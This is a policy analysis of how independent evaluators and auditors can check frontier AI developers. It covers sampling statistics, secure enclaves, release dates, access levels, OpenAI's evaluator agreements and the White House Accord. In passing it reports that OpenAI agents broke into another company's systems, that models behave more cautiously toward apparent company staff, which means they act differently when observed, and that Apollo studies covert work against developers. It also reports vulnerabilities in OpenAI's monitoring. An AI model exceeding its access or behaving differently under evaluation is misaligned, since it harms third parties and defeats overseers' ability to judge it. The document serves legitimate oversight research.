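The chance that a random sample of a given size includes a flawed question is nearly the same for a collection of 5,000 questions as for one of 50,000, if the same share is flawed. The chance is slightly higher for a small collection. If 10 out of 200 questions are flawed, checking 60 at random will find at least one about 97% of the time.

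Inspectors who check only a sample can easily miss rare flaws, as with the published samples suggested earlier. If 1% of the items are flawed, an inspector who checks 60 has only a 45% chance of finding at least one flawed item, and would have to check about 300 for a 95% chance. A small sample is also a poor defence against sabotage, because a sample of 60 has only a 12% chance of including a single bad question planted among 500.

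This calculation assumes that the inspector recognises every flaw. An inspector who notices only half of them has a 78% chance of finding at least one in the original example. The developer also must not choose the sample or know it in advance. The committee could publish the fingerprint first and then pick the questions with a lottery like the IETF's, so that nobody could fix only the 60 chosen.

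Inspectors could use the same method on other confidential material. If a developer had made 1,000 redactions in its safety reports, a cleared inspector could read 60 of the redacted passages, chosen at random, and announce how many of the redactions were justified.

### Testing without taking copies

An outside evaluation could let evaluators take the developer's model or let the developer keep the evaluators' questions. Charnock and colleagues describe several precautions that other industries already use. Evaluators can read documents in a supervised room and use accounts that expire automatically, with a log kept of every file they open. Software can also let them run some tests on a model's internal workings without giving them the model.

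A secure enclave could protect both the developer's model and the evaluators' questions. An enclave is a part of a computer whose hardware keeps the machine's owner from seeing what happens inside. The developer and evaluators first agree on a test program, and the hardware gives them a signed statement that it has loaded that program. The developer then sends the model and the evaluators send the questions, both encrypted. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test, releases the agreed results and deletes the rest.

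This would stop a developer from collecting the questions one test at a time, but both sides have to trust the maker of the hardware. Charnock and colleagues think that such tools need to become more efficient before they can handle large computations reliably. They point out that results can leak secrets too. For example, the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can help someone work out its size.

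An unusual test environment may also change how the model behaves. In August 2026, the research laboratory Transluce reported that models behaved differently depending on who the user appeared to be (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). The effects were small on average, but models tended to be more cautious with AI company employees. An evaluator using an employee's account might therefore see a slightly safer model than the public does.

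### Fixed dates for release

Records tend to stay confidential after the reasons for secrecy have passed, because nobody is penalized for keeping them closed. A committee can avoid this by deciding when to publish its records before it knows the results. For example, it might publish its minutes and any written dissents after a year, harmless test questions once it retires them, and a developer's detailed scores six months after the model's release.

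The committee should then give a sealed copy to an outside organisation, such as a national library, with instructions to publish it on the agreed date. If the committee wants a delay, it has to persuade someone independent and announce that it has asked. Readers can use the fingerprint to confirm that the published file is the original.

The release date has to be early enough for the results to affect decisions. The NSA released Skipjack five years after the review, when the government had already abandoned the Clipper chip, so the results came too late to help anyone decide whether to buy one. There may be no safe date to release a dangerous laboratory protocol, in which case the committee should use regular reviews like those suggested earlier for lasting AI findings.

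### How much access AI evaluators get

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, which combine access to the model with information about it:

| Level | What evaluators can do | Information they receive | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Question the model and read its answers | Minimal | A minor update, or a low-risk new model |
| AL2 | Also see some of its internal workings | Substantial | A significant jump in ability |
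| AL3 | Inspect the whole model and retrain it | Comprehensive | A very large jump, or a release decision that depends on the results |

They believe the levels match three standards for "appropriate" access that the EU Code of Practice sets but doesn't explain in practical terms. Evaluators also need time. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while some evaluations take more than 20 working days.

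Readers would learn from a label such as AL2 whether a reassuring result came from a serious examination or a few days of questions, but not who chose or paid the evaluator, who could redact the report, or whether the evaluator was free to disagree in public.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors examine the whole company, because even a perfect test of a model won't reveal whether staff ignored an alarm. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. The lowest, AAL-1, matches the best current practice. At AAL-2, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's own statements. An AAL-4 audit could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

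Under this proposal, companies could still pay their auditors for now, though Brundage and colleagues call for an urgent search for alternatives. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, and standard terms would make it harder for companies to seek out a lenient auditor. The public might get a redacted report, but the company's board and sometimes a regulator would see the full version. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. An audit would lapse when the facts it relied on changed, possibly within days.

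Staff of Apollo Research, METR and Transluce were among the many contributors. They know what evaluators lack, but their organisations could also benefit if audits became common.

### The evaluators inside OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research, both safety non-profits, each sent a researcher to OpenAI for a pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, staff accompanied the researchers, who used OpenAI devices that never left the building. The researchers found several vulnerabilities and wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI. They had agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact, and they couldn't independently disclose what it removed.

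On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo is checking whether models covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is examining alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's own safety tests. Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings, is helping to monitor and correct training. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings.

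Apollo's terms are the most detailed, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes many of them. Apollo will send six people for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, much as SecureBio does when it removes dangerous details.

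A separate rule covers conversations with staff. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a weekend, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way, such as from a log. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Under the pilot's terms, by contrast, METR and Redwood could not reveal redactions on their own.

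OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo can interview. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026), Apollo must also send follow-up questions about confidential information through OpenAI. An employee with a complaint may never meet the evaluators, or may not want to speak if managers know about the meeting.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the evaluators' teams. It argues that the agreements fall short of the "employee-like access" Sam Altman promised in September. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers OpenAI has approved.

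Anthropic's offer has similar limits. In September, Dario Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators about the same access as the company's own risk teams and the right to publish. According to Krywko, Anthropic would keep the right to redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, still expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question". She also worries that evaluators who work alongside employees will come to think like them.

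These rules would be easier to trust if a cleared outsider could inspect the redactions and say whether the missing words were confidential or merely embarrassing, without having to publish them.

### The auditor in the White House Accord

OpenAI says its agreements also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which it signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the voluntary accord has four layers. Each company promises to monitor its models and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls, and a committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

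The companies met administration officials on 3 December, CNA (2026) reported. Each agreed that by 31 December it would hire the auditor, form the internal team and announce how it would introduce its internal controls. The board committee would aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review whether the company was complying.

The accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, so each company can choose its own. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) reproduces most of the wording. The passages on auditors set no rules on redaction or on publishing criticism. An auditor could report a serious problem to the board without the public ever hearing about it.

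| | Who chooses the reviewer | Who pays | Who can redact | Can the reviewer publish criticism? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | The company, under standard terms | Often the company, until someone finds a better way | The auditor and company, in the public version only | The company mustn't influence the conclusions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI | Unclear | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information | Yes, with limits on evidence and staff interviews |
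| METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear | Publication is planned, but the rules on criticism are unclear |
| The accord's auditor | Each company | Presumably each company | No stated rule | No stated rule |

The companies could fill in the last row without revealing secrets. They could publish each auditor's name and fee, the allowed reasons for redacting a report, and a promise that the auditor can publicly disagree with the company's account.

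### Do auditors need standards first?

Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, points out in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to be an auditor or what independence requires. A company could therefore keep its promise by hiring either a strict outsider or a firm that helped design the controls being audited. Schellman sells AI assurance and could gain from rules that favour accredited assessors, but the accord does lack these definitions.

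Nobody has agreed on what an AI auditor should measure. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors intend, and that people disagree about which risks matter most. A financial auditor can compare accounts with established rules, and a smartcard laboratory has a shared point table, but an AI auditor who declares a model "acceptably safe" may be using a threshold that the developer invented.

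Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents can't get anything done without people to explain them. He also thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, which few organisations could provide.

Waiting for complete standards before starting audits would delay the standards themselves, because nobody can write a good standard for audits that nobody has tried. METR and Redwood found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring without such a standard. According to Mother Jones, the researchers who investigated July's Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, had only six days on site and had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or overconfident. A future standard could address these problems by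 requiring more time, or human checks of a random sample of the agents' conclusions.

Auditors can already answer factual questions, such as whether a monitoring system covered every agent, whether the company tested the model it later released, or whether a test file matches its fingerprint. They can also publish how much access they had. They should be much more reluctant to certify that a model is safe until someone other than its developer has set the pass mark.
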